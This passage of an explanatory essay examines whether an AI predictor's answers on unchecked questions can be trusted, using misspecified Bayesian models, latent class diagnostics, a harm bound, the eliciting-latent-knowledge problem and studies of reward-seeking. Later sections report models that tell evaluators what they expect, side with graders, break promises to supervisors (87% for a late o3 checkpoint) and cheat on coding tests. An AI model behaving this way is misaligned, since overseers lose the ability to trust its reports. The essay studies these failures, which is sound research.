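which is largest when a is 1. As the pairs accumulate, the posterior for the sites' accuracy therefore piles up at 100%. When both sites call a seller honest, the model's probability for T is a<sup>2</sup> / [a<sup>2</sup> + (1 − a)<sup>2</sup>], and that goes to 100% as well.

| Accuracy assumed in the model | Predicted agreement | Divergence per pair | Probability of T if both sites say "honest" |
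|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 0.56 bits | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.29 bits | 99% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.14 bits | 99.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| Reality | 100% | | 80% |

After only 100 pairs, the system's answer on T is above 99.99%, and its predictions of the verdicts are nearly perfect. It predicts that the two sites will always agree, with both saying "honest" half the time and "cheat" the other half, and they do. Anybody who judged the system only by these predictions would find no fault with it, even though its estimate about the sellers is off by 20 points.

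A's real accuracy, 80%, gives the worst fit in the table. A model that treats the sites as independent can explain their perfect agreement only if they are always right, so fitting the data moves the estimate away from the correct value. The divergence at 100% is zero when computed on the verdicts alone. It would be infinite if the sum included T, because the model rules out both sites being wrong, and they are both wrong about a fifth of sellers.

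### When the truth turns up later

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to measure a diagnostic test's accuracy but have no "gold standard", a definitive test to compare it with. One solution is to give several imperfect tests to the same people and fit a latent class model, which treats whether each person has the disease as an unobserved variable. The simplest version assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), Pepe and Janes derive formulas for how this model turns agreement between three tests into estimates of their accuracy, and warn that the estimates "clearly have no basis" if independence fails.

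Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, discusses cases in which researchers had a gold standard and could check a latent class model's estimates about a variable missing from its data. In one case, 666 people took three hearing tests. The model estimated that the first test wrongly flagged 12.9% of people with normal hearing, but the gold standard put the figure at 40.1%. The model underestimated the false positive and false negative rates of all three tests. It also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, compared with 42% according to the gold standard.

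Another case is closer to the question about the seller because it involves something people might want to hide. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about failing or near-failing grades. The latent class model estimated that only 2.1% of those with such a grade had denied it on the first question, but university records showed that 26.2% had. A graduate who conceals a bad grade on one question will probably conceal it on the next, and the model classifies consistent denials as truthful.

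Spencer traces the pattern to a theorem by Uebersax. Under widely applicable conditions, a latent class model in effect defines its hidden classes to minimize the estimated error rates. The variable labelled "impaired hearing" ends up representing whatever the three tests have in common. This is a small, measured example of the drift in meaning that Bengio could not rule out for a Scientist AI.

When a model is wrong, larger samples can make its intervals less likely to contain the true value. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which tended to give the same result in people with the disease. They fitted a model that assumed all four were independent. For the two linked tests, the 95% intervals for sensitivity (the share of ill people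 that a test detects) contained the true value about 18% of the time. In the data sets with 5,000 people, that fell to about 5%.

### Adding the right hypothesis

An obvious remedy for the two websites is to add the missing hypothesis. Give "B copies A" half of the prior weight, and leave the other half with "A and B are independent". If B copies A, the sites agree about every seller, whatever A's accuracy. The probability of a particular run of n agreeing pairs is then (1/2)<sup>n</sup>. Under independence, averaging over all the possible accuracies gives

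(1/2)<sup>n</sup> × 2 ∫ [a<sup>2</sup> + (1 − a)<sup>2</sup>]<sup>n</sup> da ≈ (1/2)<sup>n</sup> / n

where the integral runs from 0.5 to 1. After n pairs, the odds in favour of copying are therefore about n to 1. A thousand pairs make them 1,000 to 1, so the data identify the right mechanism with little trouble.

The earlier pairs of verdicts don't identify A's accuracy, because B only repeats A, and A calls half of the sellers honest whether it is an excellent judge or is tossing a coin. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on A's accuracy, and no number of further pairs could settle it. The posterior for A's accuracy is the same as the prior, so the system's answer on T goes to the prior mean of 75%. If the prior had been spread evenly between 90% and 100%, the same data would have led to an answer of 95%. Before any earlier pairs have come in, the answer is 80%, which is correct by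 coincidence, so learning the truth about the copying makes the answer worse.

Bayesian inference generally behaves this way when the data don't fully determine a quantity. According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), the data serve "only to locate an identifiable region", and the prior determines the posterior within that region. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) mentions an example by Moon and Schorfheide in which the posterior stays uniform over an interval that never shrinks, as it does for A's accuracy.

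Some statisticians prefer to estimate the region itself, known as the identified set. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a posterior for this set converges on the right one. For T, a system that took this approach would report "somewhere between 50% and 100%" instead of 75%. The range would be more useful to a buyer, because an epistemically cautious Predictor may give 75% either from a thousand settled cases or straight from the prior, and the buyer could tell which only from a range.

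### Safe for some questions and not others

A wrong model can be good for some purposes. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) gives the example of a widely used method for finding the topics of documents, which assumes that the words in a text are independent of each other. This assumption is obviously false, but the method works well for finding topics, although nobody would use the same model to predict the next word. The problem, Grünwald writes, is that "Bayesian inference has no mechanism to distinguish between 'safe' and 'unsafe' inferences". Both kinds come from the same posterior and look equally authoritative.

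His remedy is to define safety for one prediction task at a time. The candidates are all the probability distributions that might be true. A working distribution, which may be wrong, is used to predict some quantity U from some information V. The working distribution is safe for that task if, whichever candidate is true, its predictions are as good as one would expect if it were true itself. The strongest version of safety requires it to give the same probabilities for U given V as every candidate does. A much weaker version only requires its predictions of U to be right on average.

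In one of Grünwald's examples, an event has a probability of 90%, and a clue may be related to it in some unknown way. Conditioning every candidate distribution on the clue leaves anything from 0% to 100% possible, so using the clue seems to lose information. Grünwald instead proposes ignoring the clue and saying 90%. This is safe for any bet whose payoff depends only on the event, but unsafe if somebody can offer different bets depending on the clue.

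Answering "81%" for every late parcel, regardless of the seller's messages, is safe in the same limited way. An insurer who charges one price can rely on that figure if all 1,000 parcels are insured, but will lose money if only the customers of silent sellers buy insurance.

For the two websites, let the candidates be all the worlds in which B copies A and A's accuracy is between 50% and 100%. Once the misspecified model's accuracy estimate has reached 100%, the model is safe in the strongest sense for predicting B's verdict from A's. No distribution is safe in that sense for predicting T from the verdicts, because the right answer differs between candidates. Ignoring both sites and answering 50% is safe for bets that don't depend on the verdicts, since half of the sellers are honest in every candidate, but it doesn't help anyone choose a seller.

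Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a "safety statement" that lists the inferences it supports, although he considers his own version too complicated for everyday use. Such a list would suit the shared-mechanism argument, because we could judge each use of a procedure separately instead of judging the procedure as a whole. But somebody has to choose which possible truths to consider, and the list is only as reliable as the assumption that the actual truth is one of them.

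### A bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tries to get a guarantee about the truth instead of the posterior. It compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct, but nobody knows which. The average of their risk estimates can understate the risk if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate cannot, because it is at least as high as the correct member's.

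When there are many theories, at least one nearly always gives a high probability of harm, so the guardrail ignores theories that the evidence has made very implausible. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives. By Proposition 4.5 in the paper, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at all times and for all actions.

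The proof relies on the fact that real-world data seldom count heavily against the true theory, because that theory generates them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior always stays above δ times its prior. For example, the chance that it ever falls below a twentieth of its prior is at most one in twenty. If α is smaller than δ times the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list, and the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

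The argument doesn't require anyone to observe the harm, so it also applies to unchecked queries. Suppose an AI agent plans to pay a seller because both websites, A and B, call him honest. The harm is that he turns out to be a cheat, and the true risk of this is 20%. The agent considers eleven theories. In all of them B copies A, but A's accuracy ranges from 50% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. The data never distinguish between the theories, so all eleven stay on the list, and the bound is 50%, the risk under the most pessimistic one. The posterior average would have been 25%, but the bound errs on the side of caution by overstating the risk.

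If we replace these with eleven theories that have the same accuracies but make the sites independent, then after 1,000 agreeing pairs, practically all of the posterior is on the theory that both sites are infallible. The "cautious" estimate of the risk is then 0%. No value of α helps much, because the guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior (the realizability condition), and here the true theory's prior is zero.

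Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two theories that bear on unchecked queries, one in which "harm" means harm that has occurred and one in which it means harm that somebody has recorded. As long as the recording works, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the recording ever fails, the data, which come from the records, will favour the wrong theory. But with a small enough α, both theories probably stay on the list until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, a guardrail could use it to block the first attempt.

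The paper also tests the bound in a simulated game. In each of up to 25 turns, an agent chooses among ten options with random payouts, and a payout above a certain threshold "explodes" and ends the game. There are 1,024 possible settings for the payouts, all equally probable at the start, and the true one is always among them, so realizability holds by design. Even then, enforcing the bound can greatly reduce the agent's earnings. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 1 in 20,000, and with α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

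Outside a game, someone has to establish that realizability holds. An unsigned note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that for a system dealing with the open world, this amounts to verifying that its world model is adequate, which is "a restatement of the safety problem the bound ...". The note acknowledges that the theorem is sound and that the paper states its condition openly, but argues that anyone who could confirm the condition would hardly need the bound.

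This seems right for the websites. The designer has to think of "B copies A" to know that it belongs among the theories, and by then the designer has already found the main flaw in the model. The question is whether a designer can get realizability without inspecting the theories one by one.

### Very broad model classes

The model class in the Scientist AI proposal would include practically every theory that anyone could write down, in order to satisfy realizability (Requirement 3.11 in the 2026 paper). Bengio and colleagues allow models of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which could express every known scientific theory. Nobody has to think of copying in advance, because the class already includes a program in which B copies A.

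This answers half of the objection well. Believing that the truth is expressible is much easier than finding it. A broad class would keep the system from becoming 100% confident in T, because the theory that B copies A is short and would soon become more probable than its rivals.

Keeping a broad set of theories is a bigger problem for the harm bound. If the shortest correct theory is 1,000 bits long and each bit halves its prior, a 95% guarantee needs an α smaller than 10<sup>−302</sup>. Almost any theory that the data have not flatly refuted would then stay on the list, including some in which even the most harmless action leads to disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, noting that under some simple theories harmless actions might count as harmful however much data there is.

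Diagnostic testing offers a modest version of the same choice. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests on 500 people and found that wrongly assuming independence biased the results. Models that allowed for dependence lost little precision, so Keddie and colleagues recommend them even to researchers who are unsure whether there is any dependence. But Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that adding terms for dependence can leave more unknowns than the data can determine, in which case there is no unique estimate.

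When there is no data for a query, then, a broader class of models can turn a confident wrong answer into an explicitly uncertain one. This helps a guardrail that blocks actions when the answer is uncertain. It doesn't make the answer accurate, because the requirement that the data be informative covers only what can be learned from observations.

### Making the data count for less

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior, so each observation counts for less. This can work very well when the model counts the same evidence several times. With the five complaints, four of which are copies, a power of one fifth reduces 18<sup>5</sup> to 18 and gives the correct odds of 2 to 1.

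But somebody has to choose the power. If they know that four complaints are copies, they can delete those four. Otherwise they might try several powers and keep the one that predicts new data best. For the websites, this test would favor no tempering, because the ordinary posterior soon predicts the verdicts perfectly. A power of one half would only make 1,000 pairs count as 500, and the estimate of the sites' accuracy would still go to 100%. On a query with no data of its own, tempering only delays the mistake, because it does not change which hypothesis fits the observations best.

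### Cutting feedback

Another repair is to divide the model into modules and stop a suspect module from influencing the others. Suppose that before site B existed, courts settled 100 of the cases on which site A had given a verdict, and A was right in 80 of them. A and B then give the same verdict as each other on 1,000 cases. If the model assumes independence, the ordinary posterior estimate of the sites' accuracy is about 99%, because the 1,000 agreements outweigh the court cases. Cutting the feedback means estimating accuracy from the court cases alone and then using that estimate, unchanged, to interpret the agreements.

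The accuracy then stays at about 80%, which is correct. The answer on T falls only to about 94%, because the model still treats B's verdict as independent support for A's. If the model also allowed for copying, the answer would be about 80%. Without any court cases, the cut leaves the accuracy at its prior, and under independence the answer on T stays at about 85% however many pairs are added.

Cutting is therefore useful mainly when some cases of the same kind have known answers, because it protects a small amount of good evidence from a large amount of bad evidence. For intentions, there may be no good evidence to protect. Even if a court did settle some cases, those cases might be unusual, perhaps because the seller was careless enough to leave proof. Using them to judge other sellers would again depend on premise 3.

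### Checking the fit

In a posterior predictive check, statisticians use the fitted model to generate artificial data and compare it with the real data. A clear difference means something is wrong with the model. The model of the websites passes this check because the sites practically always agree in both the artificial and the real data.

With more sources to compare, a wrong assumption may be detectable. Okkaoglu and colleagues measured how well related checks of fit work on their four simulated tests. Depending on the method, the checks detected that something was wrong in 65% to 74% of cases. But they pointed to the two linked tests only 10% to 12% of the time, and to the two unlinked tests 50% to 65% of the time.

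This happens because fitting the model to the strongest agreement distorts its other estimates. In one set-up, all the tests were 90% accurate for both ill and healthy people, and the linked tests agreed on 87% of people. The model predicted 86%, but the fit made its estimates of the other tests' accuracy wrong. As a result, it predicted that the two unlinked tests would agree on 79% of people, when they agreed on 82%. A researcher who followed the check would have added a link between the wrong pair.

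A check can only compare things that are in the data, so for an unchecked query it can test what surrounds the model's answer but not the answer itself. Including more kinds of data can still help. If B repeats A's spelling mistakes, a check that looks at the text of the verdicts will reveal the copying, but not whether A was right about the seller.

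## Training feedback cannot tell some procedures apart

An AI system can work out the right answer and still give a different one. For example, it may conclude that a seller never meant to send a parcel, but report what a sensible person would conclude from the seller's messages. On questions people can check, the two conclusions are usually the same, so people may not be able to tell from a long record of correct answers which one the system reports.

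### The direct translator and the human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in a network with two parts. A predictor learns to forecast observations, and to do this well it has to work out things the observations don't show directly. A reporter then learns to answer people's questions by reading the predictor's internal state. People can only train the reporter on questions they can answer confidently themselves, and they hope it will also answer harder questions honestly.

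At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training if the people who write the training answers made no mistakes. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's state represents the seller's intentions and puts it into words. The human simulator uses only what a person would see, such as the messages and the tracking page, to predict what that person would conclude. Both would give the same answers in training. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome of training to a coin flip.

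If the trainers are sometimes wrong, the human simulator has an advantage because it can reproduce their mistakes. The direct translator loses marks whenever it is right and the trainers are wrong.

### Attempts to favour the translator

Researchers could try to fix this by training on cases that would fool the simulator. For example, they could pay people to cheat buyers convincingly and then say what they had intended. A reporter that simulated an ordinary buyer would fail on these cases. But a reporter that simulated a very careful buyer, who looks for every trick that people can think of, would pass. It would go wrong only when the predictor had detected a trick that no person would think of. AI assistants could teach the trainers more tricks, but Christiano and colleagues point out that discovering things by training a network may take fewer resources than teaching them to people.

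They also consider penalties based on how a reporter works instead of what it answers. For each penalty, they give a reason to expect the translator to do better and a case where it would not.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is complicated enough, translating it is more complex than modelling a person |
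| Computing time | The translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | Human reasoning about the training questions may be quick to imitate |
| Using late steps of the predictor's calculation | The predictor may establish the truth before it works out what people will see | It is sometimes clear early on that people will be fooled |
| Working with many different predictors | The translator works only with the predictor it has learned to read | The simulator can memorise one predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
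| Inconsistent answers | The simulator may report a trick in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one | The simulator can learn to pass the consistency checks that people apply |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which is to reward answers that are hard to predict or that change when the predictor's state changes, since a translator's answers would depend on details that people can't see. But a simulator could use those details as random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find plausible.

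These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case, and the team thought that several of the penalties made the simulator's task harder.

### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have chance nodes for facts about the world, decision nodes for a system's choices, and utility nodes for the score that training tries to maximise. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a decision node shows what information the system has when it decides.

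Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then chooses an answer. If the question is about one of the measurements, the developers can score its answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. But nobody has measured the sunshine. In the diagram, arrows lead from sunshine to the measurements because sunshine affects them. The system can therefore use the measurements to make an informed guess about sunshine. No arrow leads directly from sunshine to the score, because developers can't base a score on something they don't observe.

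Evaluators can still score answers about sunshine by their own best guess. Suppose an evaluator assumes that warm, dry days are sunny, but the system has learned that a strong southerly wind can bring warm, dry weather under thick cloud.

| Report | In the training data? | System's best guess | Evaluator's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, dry, calm | Yes | Sunny | Sunny |
| Cold, wet, calm | Yes | Not sunny | Not sunny |
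| Warm, dry, strong southerly wind | No | Not sunny | Sunny |

A system that always gives its own best guess and one that always gives the evaluator's best guess both get full marks in training, but they give different answers on the first warm, windy day.

### Honesty and truthfulness

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the answer the system considers most probable. They illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong and the referee repeats their call, he is honest but not truthful.

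Developers can reward truthful answers when they know the truth, but they usually can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see what the system believes. Under some technical conditions, if the available information settles the answer and the system is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones (Theorem 4.1). Rewarding truthful answers then rewards honesty too, but only on questions for which the evaluator knows the truth.

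The theorems are about systems that Friedl and colleagues call robustly capable, meaning they get the best possible score under every change in circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers keep scoring answers against another weather station. A robustly capable reporter would stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

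### The impossibility theorem

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions but would make some in other conditions. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable in the training conditions, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. Under these assumptions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the evaluator's answers, instead of an honest system. This term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be a program.

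The proof compares two scoring rules. One gives a point for the answer that is most probable given the system's information, and the other gives a point for agreeing with the evaluator. In the training conditions, the same answers earn full marks under both rules. A system that maximises agreement with the evaluator in all conditions gets full marks in training under either rule, so an indifferent training method may produce it. On a warm, windy day, that system will answer "sunny", although cloud is more probable given its information.

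Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes is the only way to get the best score. Unpredictable mistakes needn't have this effect, since the system can't improve its score by trying to copy them.

This is a problem for premise 3 of the shared-mechanism argument even when premise 1 is true. An evaluation simulator can use a single procedure for every question, but that procedure is reliable only where the evaluator is right, which includes all the checked queries.

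### How much the theorem rules out

The proof assumes indifference, meaning that training could produce any system that gets full marks, so it only has to show that a simulator is one of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show how likely training is to produce a simulator. It shows that no method relying only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest system, but such a method could still succeed 999 times in 1,000.

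Whether a training method counts as indifferent also depends on what its developers know. It would no longer count as indifferent if they learned that training strongly favours simple procedures and that translating is simpler than simulating. There is some evidence for such a preference. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that networks tend to learn simpler functions first, and that strong models trained on weaker models' answers avoid some but not all of the weaker models' mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect systematic mistakes to be the hardest to avoid.

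As a rough model, suppose training works like Bayesian updating and the translator starts out 1,000 times more probable than the simulator because it is simpler. A million correct training answers leave the odds at 1,000 to 1, because both reporters predict them equally well. But suppose we expect each reporter to match a training answer 99% of the time. Then each mistake that only the simulator predicts multiplies the simulator's odds by 99. After two such mistakes, the simulator is ahead by about 10 to 1. So a preference for simplicity could be enough to favour the translator if the training answers are perfect, but a few predictable mistakes could cancel it.

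A commenter on the LessWrong post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)* argues that training strengthens whichever internal computations led to the rewarded answers, rather than choosing between finished procedures. On this view, flawed grading need not select a system that exploits the flaws. If this is right, the result depends heavily on how the system answered before the feedback began. A network that already based its answers on its own conclusions would probably continue to, but an ordinary language model has learned to continue human text, which is closer to what a simulator does.

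The theorem also doesn't cover training that uses evidence from inside the network. If developers could read what the weather reporter believed about the sunshine, they could reward it for reporting that belief, even without knowing whether the sun had shone. Friedl and colleagues suggest such feedback as future work. It would require a method of reading beliefs that works for sunshine as well as temperature, and developers can test such a method most easily on temperature.

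### Whether it covers the Scientist AI

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems that are not agents, and name the Scientist AI as an example. Their definition of an honest answer would need some adjustment to fit it, because they define an honest answer as a single best guess, but a Scientist AI would give probabilities.

A bigger difference is that the Scientist AI would not learn about intentions from an evaluator's marks. Its latent truth variables partly solve the problem, because they make the training objective favor some answers about hidden facts over others. If that objective has a single best solution, as Bengio and colleagues require, and training reaches it, then training does distinguish between those answers.

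But developers may not know whether training has reached that solution, or whether the latent variables have kept their meaning. Until they find out, the theorem describes their position. It even simplifies their problem by assuming that they and the system share the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables.

### Supervisors who see only text

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions. Their example is a question about the conclusions of "Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study". If the study exists, they count only its real conclusion as honest. If it doesn't, the model has to decline to answer. A model that sees only the question will behave the same way in both cases, so it can't respond honestly more than half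 the time in both.

Letting the model look up documents could solve this, but then the paper's second theorem applies. If checking an invented answer takes more resources than the supervisor has, the supervisor gives it the same reward whether or not the study exists, so that reward can't train the model to treat the two cases differently.

The first of these results is less worrying than it sounds because its definition of honesty depends on the state of the world, which makes it closer to what Friedl and colleagues call truthfulness. A model that gave a 60% chance that the study exists could be reporting its beliefs accurately and still fail the test. Mason and Anand also limit their claims to supervision while a model is in use, when checks have to be quick, and exclude slower, more careful checking during training.

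Their experiments use AUC to measure how well various signals separate correct answers from invented ones. AUC is the chance that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random invented one, so guessing scores 0.5. Confidence stated in words, tested in models from four families, scored only 0.28 to 0.36 because the models expressed the most confidence when inventing answers. Token entropy, which measures how spread out a model's probabilities are for each next piece of text, scored 0.757. At every level of checking the researchers tried, it also caught 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points more of the errors than the text-based methods did.

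Text may still be useful despite these figures, because a signal that scores 0.28 scores 0.72 when reversed. A supervisor who distrusted the most confident answers would have done nearly as well as one who used entropy. Entropy also failed on citations, because models were more certain of invented ones than of real ones. A signal that works on most questions can thus mislead on a particular kind, and the researchers could discover this only because they knew which citations were real.

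### Do trained models side with the grader?

None of this shows whether real training produces systems that try to satisfy their evaluators. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a grader, usually a program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in such a run, before any safety training.

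A model that does what the grader rewards and one that does what its developers intend will behave identically if the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, giving it the false belief that the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code but OpenAI's leaders want double ones. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following what it believes the grader rewards over what it believes OpenAI's leaders want.

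Telling the model about the grader in its instructions would have been simpler, but the model might not have believed them or might have recognised a test. Giving the leaders the opposite preference was also important, because in early trials without it, models often assumed that everyone shared the grader's preference. Following that preference therefore didn't show whether a model was trying to satisfy the grader or the leaders.

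On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the grader's rival was OpenAI's leaders, users or an invented EU law. Its choices between those other parties changed comparatively little. A summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also describes a late version of the model that answered "4" when asked for a random odd number, next to a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones.

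In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without it. The researchers trained some copies of the model to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others to believe that the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

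| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who tested the late version only when it believed that graders reward honesty would have seen it break 9% of its promises and had no reason to expect 87%. After either kind of training, the early version broke its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, so the differences are more informative than the individual percentages.

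They checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right party for all three copies on short programming tasks. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

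The main limitation is that the trend comes from a single training run. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers also doubts that invented documents will keep convincing more capable models. Another commenter notes that the study looked only at behaviour. It therefore doesn't show whether siding with the grader and siding with the user involve different computations inside the model.

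### Describing the evaluator to the model

Harris and colleagues try to use a model's ability to predict its evaluator. During training, they attach a description of the evaluator to each example. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training and hope the model will answer to suit that evaluator.

In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. If all values in that range are equally likely, agreeing earns 1 point on average, the same as telling the truth. Apart from some technical adjustments to the reward, the feedback favored neither response.

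Training without descriptions barely changed the models' rate of false agreement, which was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after. One would expect this if feedback can't separate two procedures and the model's earlier habits determine which one it uses.

Harris and colleagues trained other models with a label that revealed the value of s. They then tested these models with a label that had not been used in training, for an evaluator who gives no reward for false agreement. The average rate of false agreement fell to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Results differed between runs, because the models learned to use the label in six of the nine training runs but not in the other three. Models trained with randomly shuffled labels did no better than those trained without labels.

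### A predictor trained without reinforcement learning

The results on o3 apply only indirectly to a system like the Scientist AI, which would have no grader. If models' tendency to side with graders comes from reinforcement learning, as Højmark and colleagues suspect, a predictor trained from scratch without reinforcement learning should not develop it. Fine-tuning an existing model is riskier, because that model may already have the tendency.

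But a system can learn to reproduce other people's judgments without any grader. In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues used only supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on politically slanted responses and compared how it handled matching requests from opposite political sides. The share of response pairs that were even-handed fell from 82.0% before training to 49.8% afterwards. When each training example came with a correct label such as "strong progressive", and the test asked for an unbiased response, the share was 64.8%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. Harris and colleagues treat the size of the effect with caution because the AI model that scored the responses belonged to the same family as the one that wrote the training examples.

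This is closer to the Scientist AI's situation and gives some support to the plan to label each claim with its source. But the Scientist AI would have to go further and give the fact itself instead of another source's opinion.

Harris and colleagues could confirm that the models had understood what a strict evaluator wants on the sums, because anyone can add two digits. If they had asked for the verdict of an evaluator who knows what the seller intended, a model could have taken that to mean a very perceptive person, and nobody could have detected this misreading from its answers.

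## Experiments on small networks whose correct answers are known

Researchers can avoid this problem in small invented worlds, where they can compare a network's answers with the exact posterior or the law that generated the data, even on questions they left out of training.

### Learning from a simulator

Most of these experiments use amortized inference. To apply it to the small world model of sellers, somebody would write the model as a program. On each run, the program makes the seller a cheat with a probability of 10%, decides at random whether he stops replying, and shows a network only the messages. The network gives a probability that he is a cheat, and its penalty is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to the truth. For silent sellers, the average penalty is 1.13 bits if the network always answers 10%, and 0.89 bits, the lowest possible, if it always answers 31%. Training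 that minimises the penalty therefore leads the network to the posterior, although nobody has written Bayes' rule into it.

The network can be trained on the sellers' intentions here because the program sets them. For real sellers, this training would be only as good as the programmer's assumptions about cheats.

The penalty is also an average over simulated sellers. If the program never produces a seller who sends forty messages a day, the network's answer about him doesn't affect the penalty, so nothing in the training objective makes that answer a good one. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, contrasts this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method that does a fresh calculation for each data set. When real data differ from the simulations, a trained network's answer can drift away from its own model's posterior and may not correspond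 to any Bayesian update. Unfamiliar data can therefore cause inference error in addition to model error.

### Networks that match the posterior

Müller and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks trained on samples from a prior learn to approximate the predictions that Bayes' rule gives for that prior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) measured how closely small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this. In one task, a secret code pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. Before each new pair, the correct answer is to spread the probability evenly over the outputs that haven't appeared yet. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible codes, too many for the network to memorise. The researchers compared the uncertainty in the network's answers with the exact value, which is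 log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.3 bits, when ten outputs remain. On 2,000 new codes, the two differed by an average of 0.003 bits.

In another task, a system moves at random between five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The network gets the system's probabilities at the start and then has to keep updating as the symbols arrive. It trained only on sequences of 20 steps, so longer sequences test whether the updating still works. The researchers also trained a variant whose top two layers lack attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier parts of its input.

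| Length of sequence | Average error, full network | Average error, variant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (as in training) | 0.000075 bits | 0.0016 bits |
| 30 steps | 0.0125 bits | 0.555 bits |
| 50 steps | 0.0288 bits | 1.79 bits |

With five options, uncertainty cannot exceed 2.3 bits, so an error of 1.79 bits is very large. Both networks were practically perfect at 20 steps, but only the full network stayed accurate on longer sequences. Someone who had seen only the results at 20 steps would have had little reason to trust one network more than the other.

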